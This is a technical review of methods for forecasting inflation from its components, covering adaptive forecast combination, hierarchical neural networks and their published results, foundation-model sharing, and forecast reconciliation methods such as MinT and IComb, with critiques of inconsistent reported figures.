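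A forecaster does not know in advance which regime is coming, so the three forecasts were combined using weights that adapt to their errors. Each month the algorithm multiplies each forecast's weight by $e^{-0.5\times\text{error}}$, rescales the weights to sum to one, and spreads 2% of the total evenly so that no forecast drops out permanently. If one forecast misses by 0.2 points and another by 0.6, the first forecast's weight rises 22% relative to the second's before the 2% is spread. For forecasts six months ahead, the average weight on the quotes rose from 0.21 before 2020 to 0.41 afterwards.

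The combination matched the ARIMA before 2020 and had a 16% lower error on average afterwards. Most of that gain remains without the quotes. The last two columns of the table compare the combination with and without them, and after 2020 the quotes lowered the error by an average of 2.9%. That improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.001), while the difference before 2020 is not (p = 0.55).

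The price-quote forecast entered the combination only after passing a statistical screen against each rival. It could pass by being better over the full sample or over some stretch of six to twelve months. It passed only the second test against the ARIMA (p = 0.041) and only the first against the economic series (p = 0.026). Because the forecast had two chances against each rival, the screen was easier to pass than its 5% level implies.

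More detail did not help further. The price-quote forecast got worse in both periods when it used 29 statistics per category instead of 11. Pooling all the predictors in one large tree model gave errors about 20% higher than the combination's before 2020 and 4% higher afterwards. In a breakdown by predictor group, most of the 2.9% gain came from the centre and tails of the distribution of price changes, but over a third came from indicators for the month of the year, which both rivals already had in some form. The share of prices that changed at all contributed nothing.

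### Choosing the weights to predict

A bottom-up forecaster weights components by spending, but spending shares need not be the best weights for prediction. In the earlier two-component example, the headline equation gave energy 16% of the total weight, against 10% of spending. Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Forward-Looking Core Inflation*, estimate such weights from the data and call the resulting index Albacore. For a horizon of $h$ months, they look for the non-negative weights $w_i$, summing to one, that minimise

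$$\sum_t\Big(\bar\pi_{t+1:t+h}-\sum_iw_i\pi_{i,t}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i(w_i-s_i)^2$$

where $\bar\pi_{t+1:t+h}$ is average headline inflation over the next $h$ months, $\pi_{i,t}$ is component $i$'s current inflation, and $s_i$ is its spending share. Like a Bayesian prior, the penalty $\lambda$ pulls the weights toward the shares, and with a very large $\lambda$ the index is simply the headline.

A second version sorts the components by their price change each month and gives weights to positions in the ranking instead of to items. It resembles a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme changes, except that the amount trimmed on each side is estimated from the data. In tests on the United States and the euro area, both versions improved forecasts of medium-term inflation before and after the pandemic, and the ranked version improved them more. Unlike a bottom-up forecast, the method doesn't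 forecast the components, so a central bank can't use it to see where price pressure is likely to come from.

### A comparison that would settle the question

Most of these tests change several things at once. A useful test would keep the model and the outside predictors the same and compare three forecasts of the headline: one from its own past, one that adds its components' past, and a bottom-up forecast that sums forecasts of the components. If the second and third did equally well, any gain over the first would come from the components' information, and a forecaster would not need to sum component forecasts. Each forecast would use only the weights and data published at the time, and the researchers would fix the models before seeing the results so that they could not pick the best of fifteen afterwards. They would also need to score the forecast ranges and test the bottom-up forecast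 against the direct one, instead of testing both against a third.

The main difficulty is sample size. By the formula above, detecting a 3% gain when the errors have a correlation of 0.95 takes about 430 independent monthly forecasts, or 36 years. No country has that much stable data, and reweighting every January makes the data less stable still. The practical approach is to run the same protocol in many countries. Twenty countries would supply much less than twenty times the evidence, because global shocks such as the one in 2021 hit them all together. But their inflation would also be calm or turbulent at different times, and researchers need that variation to separate the effect of turbulence from the effect of one unusual episode.

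## Does a link to the parent improve component forecasts?

Two studies test the parent link by comparing a hierarchical network with the same network trained separately for each index. Barkan and colleagues tested the HRNN, which draws a child's parameters toward its parent's. Vilenko repeated the comparison on other data and added BiHRNN, which also draws a parent's parameters toward its children's. Vilenko's thesis supervisor, Noam Koenigstein, is one of the HRNN's authors. In both studies, the linked networks had lower average errors across the components than the unlinked ones. The size of the gain is uncertain because the published figures contain inconsistencies. Neither study shows that the gain comes from the official tree, since drawing each network toward some other sensible set of parameters might work as well.

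### 424 US indices, 1994 to 2019

Barkan and colleagues tested every model on the last 30% of each index's history, then averaged its RMSE relative to an AR(1) across all 424 indices.

Three of the comparison models are ablations, which remove or replace one part of a model to show what that part contributes. The first uses a single GRU for the whole tree. The second uses an independent GRU for each index, with no parent links. The third also gives each index its own GRU, but feeds it the past changes of the five most correlated indices as well as its own.

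The table gives average relative RMSE for the next month and for nine months ahead, the longest horizon in the test.

| Model | Next month | Nine months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HRNN | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Independent GRUs | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| GRUs fed with correlated series | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| AR(4) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAR(4) | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The HRNN's RMSE was 6% lower than that of the independent GRUs one month ahead and 10% lower nine months ahead. Boosted trees, which used only the last four changes, did as well as the independent GRUs at short horizons and better at longer ones.

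The single GRU for all indices was about 4% worse than the AR(1), so complete pooling did not work in such a small network. The GRUs that took correlated series as inputs were worse than the independent GRUs. A GRU with six input series and six numbers in its state has 234 parameters instead of nine, which is a lot to estimate from a few years of monthly data.

The HRNN's advantage was statistically significant in Diebold–Mariano tests, with p-values below 0.02. The model confidence set procedure drops models one by one until it finds no significant difference among the rest. It kept only the four versions of the HRNN, which differ in how many past months they use.

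### Where the gains appear

A parent link should help most where histories are short and noisy, and the results by level fit this expectation.

| Level | HRNN, next month | Independent GRUs, next month | HRNN, nine months | Independent GRUs, nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
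| 5 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

At levels 1 and 2 the link makes little difference. The gap then widens down the tree, although level 8 contains only seven indices.

The gains are uneven across sectors. For the next month, the HRNN clearly beat the independent GRUs in food and beverages (0.72 against 0.80) and in apparel (0.83 against 0.88). It was slightly worse in housing (0.79 against 0.77), and the two were within 0.01 of each other in energy, medical care, recreation, services and transportation. Barkan and colleagues attribute the food result to the depth of that branch, which is the most finely divided in the index. Food items may also behave more like their parents than rents and household furniture do, for example. The sector results aren't enough to distinguish between the two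 explanations.

The headline index has no parent for the HRNN to learn from. In forecasts of the headline one month ahead, the HRNN scored 1.00, compared with 0.92 for a plain neural network with one hidden layer and 0.93 for a Phillips curve.

Barkan and colleagues also repeated the test on data from 1997 to 2008 only. The HRNN scored 0.83 for the next month, against 0.86 for the independent GRUs, and the two were almost level at nine months (0.93 and 0.94). They take this as a sign that the HRNN's advantage over the AR(1) held up, and even grew, in the financial crisis. The rerun is less encouraging for the parent link, because the gap between the HRNN and the independent GRUs was smaller than in the full sample. Pooling should have mattered more in the rerun, since no index had more than about 90 months of training data.

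### Problems with the published figures

The averages are inconsistent with the breakdown by level. Nine months ahead, the independent GRUs average 0.89, but their figures for the eight levels run from 0.92 to 0.97, and a weighted average cannot be lower than every value it averages. The same inconsistency appears at three and five months ahead.

Weighting the level figures by the number of indices in each gives a different picture of the gap:

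| | HRNN | Independent GRUs | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next month, published average | 0.78 | 0.83 | 6% |
| Next month, from the levels | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7% |
| Nine months, published average | 0.80 | 0.89 | 10% |
| Nine months, from the levels | 0.83 | 0.93 | 11% |

The correction favours the link here, but the breakdown by sector points the other way. Only food and apparel have next-month gaps above 0.01, so they would have to contain roughly three quarters of all the indices for the average gap to reach the 0.064 implied by the levels. The tables may disagree because they come from different training runs or use different averaging rules.

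The benchmark rows are also odd. The AR models with two, three and four lags and the forecast that averages the last four months all have an RMSE ratio of 1.00 to the AR(1) at every horizon. The four-month average should do noticeably worse, because the typical component here has almost no persistence. For such a series, averaging four noisy readings adds a quarter to the error variance, and so about 12% to the RMSE. The same forecast did differ from the AR(1) for the headline, with a ratio of 1.05.

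The correlations raise a more serious doubt. A forecast whose correlation with the outcome is $r$ cannot have an RMSE below $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The HRNN's average correlation is 0.24, so its RMSE should be at least $0.97\sigma$. If that is 0.78 of the AR(1)'s RMSE, the AR(1)'s must be at least $1.24\sigma$. A flat line at the series' average would have done much better, with an RMSE about 0.80 of the AR(1)'s. This argument is weaker if correlations differ greatly between indexes, and a forecaster would have to estimate the average of the test months to draw the flat line. Still, the correlations suggest that most of the HRNN's 22% improvement over the AR(1) comes from the AR(1) being poor.

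From level 5 down, forecasts from the HRNN, which links each component to its parent, were no more closely correlated with the outcomes than those from the independent GRUs. At level 8 both correlations were 0.10. Yet the HRNN's RMSE was 7% lower at level 5 and 19% lower at level 8. The link therefore seems to have improved the average or the size of the forecasts at those levels, but not how well they distinguished high months from low ones.

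The gains low in the tree are also larger than a reduction in parameter noise could explain. With the 57 training months of a typical level 7 index, estimating nine parameters would raise a linear regression's RMSE by about 9%, so a perfect prior could cut it by about 8%. The reported cut is 14%. A GRU isn't a linear regression, but the independent GRUs probably had another problem too, such as training that stopped at poor parameter values. Pulling them toward almost any well-trained network might have fixed that.

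The data split gives the HRNN an unfair advantage over the independent GRUs. Barkan and colleagues cut each series at 70% of its own length, so the test months differ from series to series. An index that the BLS discontinued at the end of 1997 has test months starting in October 1996, while a parent with a full history trains on data up to August 2011. The parent's parameters therefore reflect data from months that the child's model is supposed to forecast without seeing. The advantage is probably small, because only nine numbers pass from parent to child.

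### BiHRNN on US, Canadian and Norwegian data

Vilenko used 350 US, 293 Canadian and 52 Norwegian indices, training on the first 75% of each series and testing on the rest. The table gives RMSE relative to an AR(1), first as an average over the components and then for the headline. Support vector regression fits a curve while ignoring errors inside a tolerance band.

| Model | Components, US | Canada | Norway | Headline, US | Canada | Norway |
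|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent GRUs | 1.215 | 0.892 | 0.866 | 1.015 | 1.261 | 0.724 |
| HRNN | 1.028 | 0.824 | 0.832 | 1.015 | 1.261 | 0.724 |
| BiHRNN | 0.966 | 0.795 | 0.767 | 1.052 | 1.170 | 0.655 |
| Random forest | 1.143 | 0.861 | 0.849 | 1.210 | 1.635 | 0.672 |
| Support vector regression | 1.115 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 1.280 | 1.721 | 0.848 |
| AR(4) | 1.902 | 1.684 | 1.727 | 1.749 | 1.424 | 1.296 |

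The BiHRNN forecast components most accurately in all three countries, followed by the HRNN and then the independent GRUs. The HRNN's RMSE was 15% below the independent GRUs' in the United States, where the tree has nine levels, 8% below in Canada, where it has seven, and 4% below in Norway, where it has three. This again fits the idea that the link helps more in a deeper tree.

Comparing a linked GRU with an unlinked GRU shows the link's effect on that network. A forecaster choosing a method would also want to know whether the linked network beats the best separate model of any kind. Each figure in the next table is one model's RMSE divided by another's. The best separate model is the one that performed best in the test.

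| Data | HRNN against independent GRUs | HRNN against best separate model | BiHRNN against best separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1994–2019 | 0.94 | 0.94 | not tested |
| US, later data | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Canada | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Norway | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

On the later US data, the HRNN was less accurate than a plain AR(1), and the link to the parent mostly made up for the accuracy lost by fitting a separate GRU to each series. In Canada and Norway, the HRNN beat the best separate model by 2% to 3%, and BiHRNN beat it by 3% to 10%. Choosing the best separate model after seeing the results slightly overstates how well separate models perform.

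BiHRNN's advantage over the HRNN may come from the children, but the second round of training and the tuned penalties could also explain it. Running BiHRNN without the pull from children ($\lambda_2=0$) would show how much of the gain comes from that pull, but the thesis has no such comparison. It describes an ablation with a single GRU for the whole tree, but its tables leave out the results. It also gives no results by level and no significance tests.

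The upward pull made the headline forecast 4% worse than the plain GRU's in the United States, but 7% better in Canada and 10% better in Norway. Vilenko nevertheless advises researchers to forecast the headline from its own data alone. The US and Canadian results partly support this advice, since the most accurate headline models there were an AR(1) and an AR(3), the latter with a ratio of 0.970. In Norway, BiHRNN was the most accurate model.

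However, Norway's benchmark was easy to beat. The AR(1)'s headline forecasts had a correlation of −0.58 with the outcomes, and negatively correlated forecasts always have a larger RMSE than a constant forecast equal to the average outcome. Random forests and boosted trees fitted to the headline alone also came within 3% of BiHRNN.

### Which months did the US test cover?

Vilenko gives the US period as January 2012 to September 2023, which allows at most 140 monthly changes. But the table of descriptive statistics lists 476 for the headline, enough to reach back to February 1984, and the average history at levels 2 to 6 is also longer than 140 months. The headline's largest monthly fall in that table, 1.93%, was in November 2008, more than three years before the stated start. The entry for US level 1 is also wrong. It lists 2,064 observations for 26 indices, the same total as Norway's level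 1, where 12 indices with 172 months each do give 2,064.

The difference affects which period the test covered. With 140 months of data, the last quarter of the sample runs from November 2020 to September 2023, almost all of it the inflation surge and its aftermath. With 476 months, it begins in November 2013 and includes six calm years. The month counts for Canada and Norway match their stated periods, so the test months run from September 2020 to February 2023 for Canada and from November 2019 to May 2023 for Norway. At least two of the three tests therefore largely cover a single episode, in which models trained on low and stable inflation would all have forecast poorly.

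The benchmark rows are hard to believe here too. In all three countries, the AR(4)'s RMSE is 68% to 90% higher than the AR(1)'s. With about 90 training months, three extra coefficients should raise the RMSE by less than 2%, and Barkan and colleagues found no difference between the same two models on US data. Between the two studies, the HRNN's US score rose from 0.78 to 1.03, and the independent GRUs' rose from 0.83 to 1.22. The later period may explain some of this, but both sets of scores are ratios to an AR(1) that seems to behave differently in each study. The comparison between linked and unlinked GRUs is safer because the benchmark approximately cancels out.

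### Sharing without a parent

Other recent work on components tests different ways of sharing information across series. *Chronos-2* provides the cleanest comparison because a switch controls whether the same pretrained network forecasts each series alone or also uses the other series in its group. Nothing else changes, so any difference in accuracy must come from sharing.

The test on German components had one round of forecasts a year from 2021 to 2025. The network did about as well as standard statistical methods such as ARIMA when it forecast each item alone. When it forecast the items of each broad group together, it had lower errors than ARIMA and exponential smoothing on most items, both three and twelve months ahead. The p-values are below 0.001, but they overstate the strength of the evidence because they come from up to 550 pairs of items and years, and items in the same year face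 the same shocks. The paper describes the margins between the methods as tight.

Sharing information across series lowered the average error by about 6% on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, mostly outside economics. It also helped on a set of tasks with short histories, including series that have no known relation to one another. Partial pooling would also be expected to help when histories are short. The paper's user guide warns that grouping unrelated series can make forecasts worse. It advises forecasters to test with and without sharing, and to check statistical methods as well when monthly histories are short.

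This kind of sharing uses the official tree only to decide which items to group, and the parent index is not an input in the German test. Sharing data between siblings worked in that test, although it had failed in the GRUs fed with correlated series. One likely reason is that the pretrained network doesn't have to estimate parameters from the price data. In a separate test on Australian tourism figures, the network received whole hierarchies, including the parents. The average gap between its direct forecasts and the sums of its bottom-level forecasts fell from 3.8% to 2.0% on quarterly data and from 15.2% to 4.4% on monthly data, even though the inputs didn't identify which series were totals.

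Hyndman thinks time series foundation models have changed how organisations produce forecasts but have not yet shown a general gain in accuracy (*Evaluating time series foundation model claims*).

*Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR* gives an indirect hint about how much the right links matter. It averages headline forecasts from random networks of UK items. The best versions gave every item the same coefficients on its own past. At horizons of four to six months, they improved on the Bank of England's forecasts by a median of 19%, measured by a percentage error. Versions that gave each item its own coefficients did not beat the Bank on that measure. This suggests that heavy pooling helped and that the links between items did not have to follow the official classification. Because the forecasts are for the headline, they do not show that forecasts of individual items improved.

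In an older study, *Inflation prediction in Mexico with models disaggregated by components*, Duran, Garrido and colleagues (2012) found that pooled models (panel models, models with shared trends and factor models) all forecast inflation better than separate ARIMA models for each component, though this result too is for total inflation rather than its components.

Several newer papers forecast components without testing whether a link between series helps. *Enhancing Policy Insights* found that recurrent networks beat support vector regression and random forests on the 12 main components of the euro-area index, but in Vilenko's data the independent GRUs lost to both methods in all three countries. Linsky's *Forecasting Food Inflation in Real Time with Tabular Foundation Models* used public economic data to forecast US food prices. Between December 2023 and December 2025, only one model, a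 network pretrained on tables of data, beat a constant forecast. The others had relied on extending past trends instead of on stable economic predictors. For food, at least, which outside data to use may matter more than which indices to link.

The series most useful for forecasting a component may also lie outside its branch of the index. A bakery's costs, for example, depend on flour and energy, which a consumer price index places in other branches. *Forecasting Disaggregated Producer Prices* (2025), a Czech National Bank working paper, found that tree-based methods such as random forests forecast producer prices well in a number of sectors, especially when they accounted for pipeline pressures, meaning cost increases at earlier stages of production.

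### An ablation that would isolate the tree

Unlike the independent GRUs, the HRNN both learns from a parent and has a penalty that limits how far its parameters move, so comparing the two models does not separate these effects. Comparing the HRNN with GRUs fed correlated series does not separate them either, because those GRUs have extra inputs instead of the penalty. A better experiment would keep the HRNN's objective and change only the point toward which it pulls each child's parameters.

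| Centre of the child's prior | What a gain over independent GRUs would mean |
|---|---|
| Zero | Any penalty on the parameters helps |
| One common set for all indices | Components resemble one another across the whole index |
| The average of the siblings | Related items resemble one another |
| A randomly chosen parent | Any well-trained network is a good enough guide |
| The actual parent | The official tree helps, if this beats the rows above |

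The row with random parents is the shuffled tree. The experimenter would reassign each child to a parent that does not contain it, from the same level as its true parent, so that the substitute has a similar amount of data and similar noise. In the HRNN, the link gets stronger as the correlation between parent and child rises. A child with a correlation of 0.5 with its real parent has a precision of 7.4, but with a random parent at a correlation of 0.05 it would have only 4.7. The shuffled model would then do worse partly because its links were looser. Keeping each child's original precision would remove that difference, and the experimenter could retune the general setting $\alpha$ for every version.

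One shuffled tree could score well or badly by chance, so the experiment needs many. If the tree's structure made no difference, the real tree would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of beating 99 shuffled trees. Each unit has only nine parameters, so the repetitions take little compute. If the real tree scored 0.78 and the independent GRUs 0.83, as in the first test, an average of 0.78 for the shuffled trees would mean that the real tree's structure contributed nothing, and an average of 0.83 would mean that it accounted for the whole gain.

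The same experiment could fix the other weaknesses. Every series should be tested on the same months, and no parent should be trained on data from those months. The benchmarks should include each series' past average and its past average for the same calendar month, because many food and clothing prices are seasonal and neither HRNN study compared its linked networks with a strong seasonal forecast. To test significance, the experimenter could average the difference in squared errors across all the indices in each month and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting monthly series, so that a shock that hits 300 prices in the same month counts as one event.

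## Does reconciliation gain from the adding-up rule or from combined information?

Reconciliation could improve forecasts by enforcing the adding-up rule or by combining information from different series. Researchers usually credit the rule. The actual values obey it, so forecasts that obey it should be more accurate, and the geometric guarantee for least squares seems to confirm this. Nguyen and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. Reconciliation also combines forecasts, and in almost every published test each forecast comes from the history of a different series.

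The answer affects whether a forecaster should reconcile forecasts that already add up, such as bottom-up forecasts. Reconciliation can improve them if its gain comes from combining information, but not if it comes from the adding-up rule.

### Why ideal forecasts already add up

The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the expected value given the available information. Expected values add up just as the data do, so if the expected contributions are 0.15 points for energy and 0.17 for everything else, the expected headline change given the same information is 0.32. A forecaster who knew these expected values would never need to reconcile the forecasts. Base forecasts fail to add up only because they use different information or because some of the models are wrong or badly estimated.

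The proof that MinT is optimal assumes base forecasts that are right on average given the history of every series. Past data are then useful only for measuring the noise in those forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that separate models would meet this assumption only if no component's past helped to forecast any other component.

The assumption fails for the two siblings in the earlier example, each of which passes half of its deviation to the other in the next month. A forecast from one child's own history has an error variance of 1.25, while a forecast that uses both children's histories can reach 1. The parent's direct forecast is the best possible. Subtracting the weighted sum of the children's forecasts from it leaves a gap equal to a quarter of the sum of this month's two shocks, and each child's model misses the shock to its sibling. Adding the gap to each child's forecast cuts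 the error variance to 1.125, which is half of the available gain. MinT makes this adjustment if the forecaster knows the error covariances. The adding-up rule lets the forecaster calculate the gap, and the gap improves each child's forecast because it contains information about the sibling.

### MinT as a weighted average

*A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the adding-up rule and the combination of information are inseparable in MinT. In the earlier energy example, energy's contribution has a direct forecast of 0.20 and an implied forecast of 0.12, which comes from applying the rule to the other two forecasts. A larger tree has more of these implied forecasts, one for each index above the bottom level.

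Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to weight competing forecasts of the same quantity so that the average has the smallest expected squared error. Li and colleagues show that applying the Bates-Granger formula to each bottom-level series separately and adding up the results reproduces MinT exactly. With the model errors assumed earlier, the direct energy forecast has an avoidable error variance of 0.010 and the implied one 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.004. The implied forecast therefore gets 5/7 of the weight and the direct one 2/7, which gives 0.143, the same figure as before.

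If MinT's assumption holds, the implied forecast improves the average only by cancelling noise. If the base forecasts use different histories, the implied forecast can also add information that the direct forecast lacks. MinT uses the same formula in both cases, so its accuracy alone cannot show whether added information contributed to a gain.

### Regressing outcomes on all the forecasts

Nguyen and colleagues propose a method that drops the assumption. They call it information combination, or IComb. The forecaster collects past base forecasts for all series in a table $\mathbf X$ and the matching outcomes in a table $\mathbf Y$, with one column per series. Each series' outcomes are then regressed on the forecasts for every series:

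$$\hat{\mathbf B}=(\mathbf X'\mathbf X)^{-1}\mathbf X'\mathbf Y,\qquad \tilde{\mathbf y}=\hat{\mathbf B}'\hat{\mathbf y}$$

The new forecasts add up without further adjustment. Every regression has the same predictors, so each series' coefficients are weighted sums of its past outcomes, with the same weights for every series. In each past month the headline outcome was the sum of the components' contributions, so the headline's coefficients are the sum of the components' coefficients.

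With many series, the forecasts in $\mathbf X$ are nearly collinear, so ordinary regression estimates their coefficients badly. Ridge regression reduces the problem by pulling the coefficients toward zero. It replaces $\mathbf X'\mathbf X$ with $\mathbf X'\mathbf X+\nu\boldsymbol\Lambda$, where $\nu$ sets the strength of the pull and $\boldsymbol\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix. This changes the weights on the outcomes but keeps them the same for every series, so the forecasts still add up. The whole tree has to share one $\nu$, because if it were tuned series by series, the forecasts would no longer add up. A separate lasso for each series would cause the same problem, because it could drop different predictors from different equations. Nguyen and colleagues prove that forecasts still add up under a multivariate lasso, which keeps or drops each predictor for all series at once.

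A forecaster who ran one of these regressions alone, with the same $\nu$ and without knowing that the series add up, would get the same coefficients. IComb's gains therefore come from making better use of the base forecasts, not from imposing the adding-up rule.

MinT also amounts to one regression per series, but its only predictors are the gaps. An index with 59 items and a total has only one gap, so MinT needs one coefficient per series. That is much less to estimate than the 1,830 variances and covariances counted earlier, because most of them drop out of the formula. IComb would need 60 coefficients per series.

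The difference is clearest when the forecasts already add up. Suppose the headline forecast is the sum of separate forecasts for energy and everything else, and 5% of an energy price rise reaches other prices a month later. After a 10-point jump in energy, the energy model forecasts a further deviation of 4 points. The effect has not yet appeared in other prices, so the model for everything else forecasts none and is 0.5 points too low. MinT leaves these forecasts unchanged because they add up. IComb could recover the 0.5 points with a coefficient of 0.125 on the energy forecast.

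The proof assumes that the same adding-up rule held in every past month. Component inflation rates in a price index don't meet this assumption because their shares change, so the forecaster should run the regressions on contributions to inflation instead.

### Two simulations

To isolate the role of information, Nguyen and colleagues simulated a total with two components. Both components respond equally to an unobserved factor that keeps 60% of its value from one period to the next, and each also has independent noise. The base forecasts are the best possible from each series' own history and use the true parameters, so there is no estimation error. In a second version, the forecaster of one component knows the factor's value in the next period. A finance ministry that knows the schedule of government payments would be in a similar position, as would a price index forecaster who knows that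 a regulator has approved a new electricity price.

The table gives the sum of the three mean squared errors over 10,000 one-step forecasts. The last row is the lowest expected sum that any method could reach with the information in the base forecasts.

| Method | Own histories only | One forecaster knows the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 8.600 | 7.776 |
| Least squares | 8.583 | 7.508 |
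| MinT | 8.569 | 4.343 |
| IComb | 8.484 | 3.952 |
| Lowest possible | 8.49 | 4.00 |

When each forecast uses only its own series' history, the gains are small. MinT lowers total error by 0.4% and IComb by 1.3%. Apart from simulation error, IComb's gain is the largest possible. The two components are equally sensitive to the factor and equally noisy, so the total's history already contains all the useful information about the factor, and the best forecast for each component is half the total's forecast. Nguyen and colleagues use this to show that, contrary to a common claim, top-down forecasts can be right on average if the predictable parts of the components always move in fixed proportion.

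When one forecaster knows the factor, MinT lowers the total error by 44% and IComb by 49%. MinT gets about nine tenths of IComb's gain using only the gap. The gap opens when the informed forecast departs from the other two, so it reflects most of the news, but it also reflects movements in the two uninformed forecasts. Least squares divides the gap in fixed proportions regardless of which forecaster is better informed, and lowers the error by only 3%. All three methods impose the same adding-up rule, so the rule alone cannot explain why the reductions range from 3% to 49%.

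### 112 Australian tourism series

Nguyen and colleagues then turned to real data, on nights Australians spent away from home rather than on prices. The tree has a national total, 7 states and territories, 27 zones and 77 regions, with monthly data from January 1998 to December 2019. They started with 120 months of data, forecast each series from its own past up to twelve months ahead, and rolled the exercise forward a month at a time. They did this once with ARIMA models and once with ETS, a family of exponential smoothing models with trends and seasonal patterns.

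The figures are percentage changes in mean squared error relative to the base forecasts, over all twelve horizons. Negative numbers are improvements. MinT here uses shrunken covariances, and IComb uses ridge regression with a constant, on unscaled data.

| Level | ARIMA: least squares | MinT | IComb | ETS: least squares | MinT | IComb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.7 | 16.1 | −6.3 | −0.4 | 10.4 | −7.0 |
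| States | −4.5 | 0.4 | −11.5 | −0.2 | 2.3 | −6.6 |
| Zones | −6.8 | −7.2 | −15.1 | −3.5 | −3.2 | −7.5 |
| Regions | −4.8 | −5.7 | −14.1 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −7.1 |
| All series | −2.4 | 6.0 | −9.9 | −1.1 | 4.8 | −7.0 |

IComb beat the other two methods at every level. Averaged over all series, it improved on the base forecasts at every horizon, by 8% to 12% with ARIMA and 5% to 9% with ETS. MinT improved the zone and region forecasts but made the national forecast much worse. The last row depends heavily on the national forecast, which accounts for nearly half of the summed squared error. Bottom-up forecasts of the total were worse than direct ones, by 59% with ARIMA and 34% with ETS, so the regional models probably shared a fault, such as missing a seasonal pattern that is hard to detect in one region. MinT gave the regional forecasts too much weight.

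Least squares lowered the average error at every horizon, as guaranteed, but only by 1% to 3%. This reduction is the closest estimate in the data of what the adding-up rule contributes alone, because least squares doesn't use past errors. However, its size also depends on how much the forecasts' information differs.

Some of IComb's remaining advantage may come from shrinkage rather than from other series' forecasts. A ridge regression with a constant pulls each forecast toward the series' historical average, which helps when the base forecasts are too volatile. The ETS base forecasts already had a 5% lower error than the ARIMA ones (9% lower for the regions), so part of IComb's larger gain with ARIMA may come from correcting weak models. Regressing each series on only its own base forecast would show how large this part is, but the comparison does not include that control.

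The regressions needed shrinkage because they had 112 predictors and at first only 120 months of data. Without it, their average squared error was more than four times that of the ARIMA base forecasts and nearly thirty times that of the ETS base forecasts. The version in the table improved the ARIMA average the most. The other ridge and lasso versions with a constant improved it by 1% to 8%.

### Evidence from price indices

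Few researchers have tested reconciliation on price indices. Most studies of disaggregated inflation, including the one by Martínez-Rivera and colleagues, compare only direct and bottom-up forecasts. Recent tests of reconciliation have instead used other data. Li and colleagues used electricity generation and labour force series, and Girolimetto and colleagues used US death rates and Australian unemployment.

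An early exception is Capistrán, Constandse and Ramos-Francia (2010), in *Multi-horizon inflation forecasts using disaggregated data*. They chose the best seasonal model for each of 16 indices from the Mexican CPI and forecast up to twelve months ahead. They compared these individual forecasts with two hierarchical methods, bottom-up and "optimal combination", Hyndman and colleagues' name for least-squares reconciliation. The best headline forecasts could compete with surveys of experts, which is a high standard, but that comparison does not measure how much reconciliation added to a given set of base forecasts.

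The Mexican data would suit a test of whether reconciliation gains from combined information. In *Using Seasonal Models to Forecast Short-Run Inflation in Mexico*, a working paper on the same 16 indices, Capistrán, Constandse and Ramos Francia (2009) report that seasonal movements have explained most of the variation in Mexican inflation since the central bank adopted an inflation target. If several indices share a seasonal pattern, the forecast for each may help to correct the others.

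Cobb (2018), in *Improving Underlying Scenarios for Aggregate Forecasts*, provides more detailed evidence from France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Cobb's method works with price levels and looks for the smallest percentage changes that make the forecasts agree. Let $y$ be the direct forecast of the headline, $Q$ the bottom-up forecast, and $w_jq_j$ the cost weight forecast for component $j$. The method minimises

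$$\varphi\,(\alpha y)^2+Q\sum_j\phi_j\,w_jq_j\,\beta_j^2$$

subject to the adding-up rule, where $\alpha$ and $\beta_j$ are the proportional changes to the headline and the components, and $\varphi$ and $\phi_j$ are reliability weights that the forecaster chooses. A less reliable component absorbs more of the gap.

If all the reliability weights are equal, the headline forecast is the simple average of $y$ and $Q$, and every component's price level changes by the same percentage. In the energy example, the headline forecast would be 0.34%, and both component inflation forecasts would fall by 0.04 points, to 1.96% for energy and 0.16% for everything else. When there are several intermediate groupings, the method first adjusts the components to match each group's forecast and then averages the results.

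Cobb used quarterly, seasonally adjusted data for 12 components and tested forecasts up to four quarters ahead for 2001 to 2015. The six models were a random walk in quarterly inflation, an AR(1) and four Bayesian VARs. Cobb applied each model to the headline, the 12 components and three groupings of those components. One grouping separates food and energy and splits the rest into goods and services.

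An ordinary combination averages the six models' forecasts for each series separately, while the multi-level method also links the series through the tree. Comparing the two helps show what the adding-up rule contributes. The table gives the combined error in the components' contributions relative to the best single model, with weights based on recent accuracy.

| Country and level | One quarter: ordinary | One quarter: tied | Four quarters: ordinary | Four quarters: tied |
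|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 12 components | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Germany, 12 components | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| UK, 12 components | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| France, goods and services grouping | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Germany, goods and services grouping | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| UK, goods and services grouping | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

For the 12 components, reconciliation lowered the error by about 1% at most at these horizons. The only large gains were in the UK grouping, 12% at one quarter and 8% at four, and the forecasts for that grouping were poor to begin with. Adding up its AR(1) forecasts gave a one-quarter headline error 2% above the random walk's, while adding up those for the 12 components gave an error 21% below it. The better component forecasts evidently corrected the group forecasts, so the gains look more like a result of combining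 information than of making the forecasts add up.

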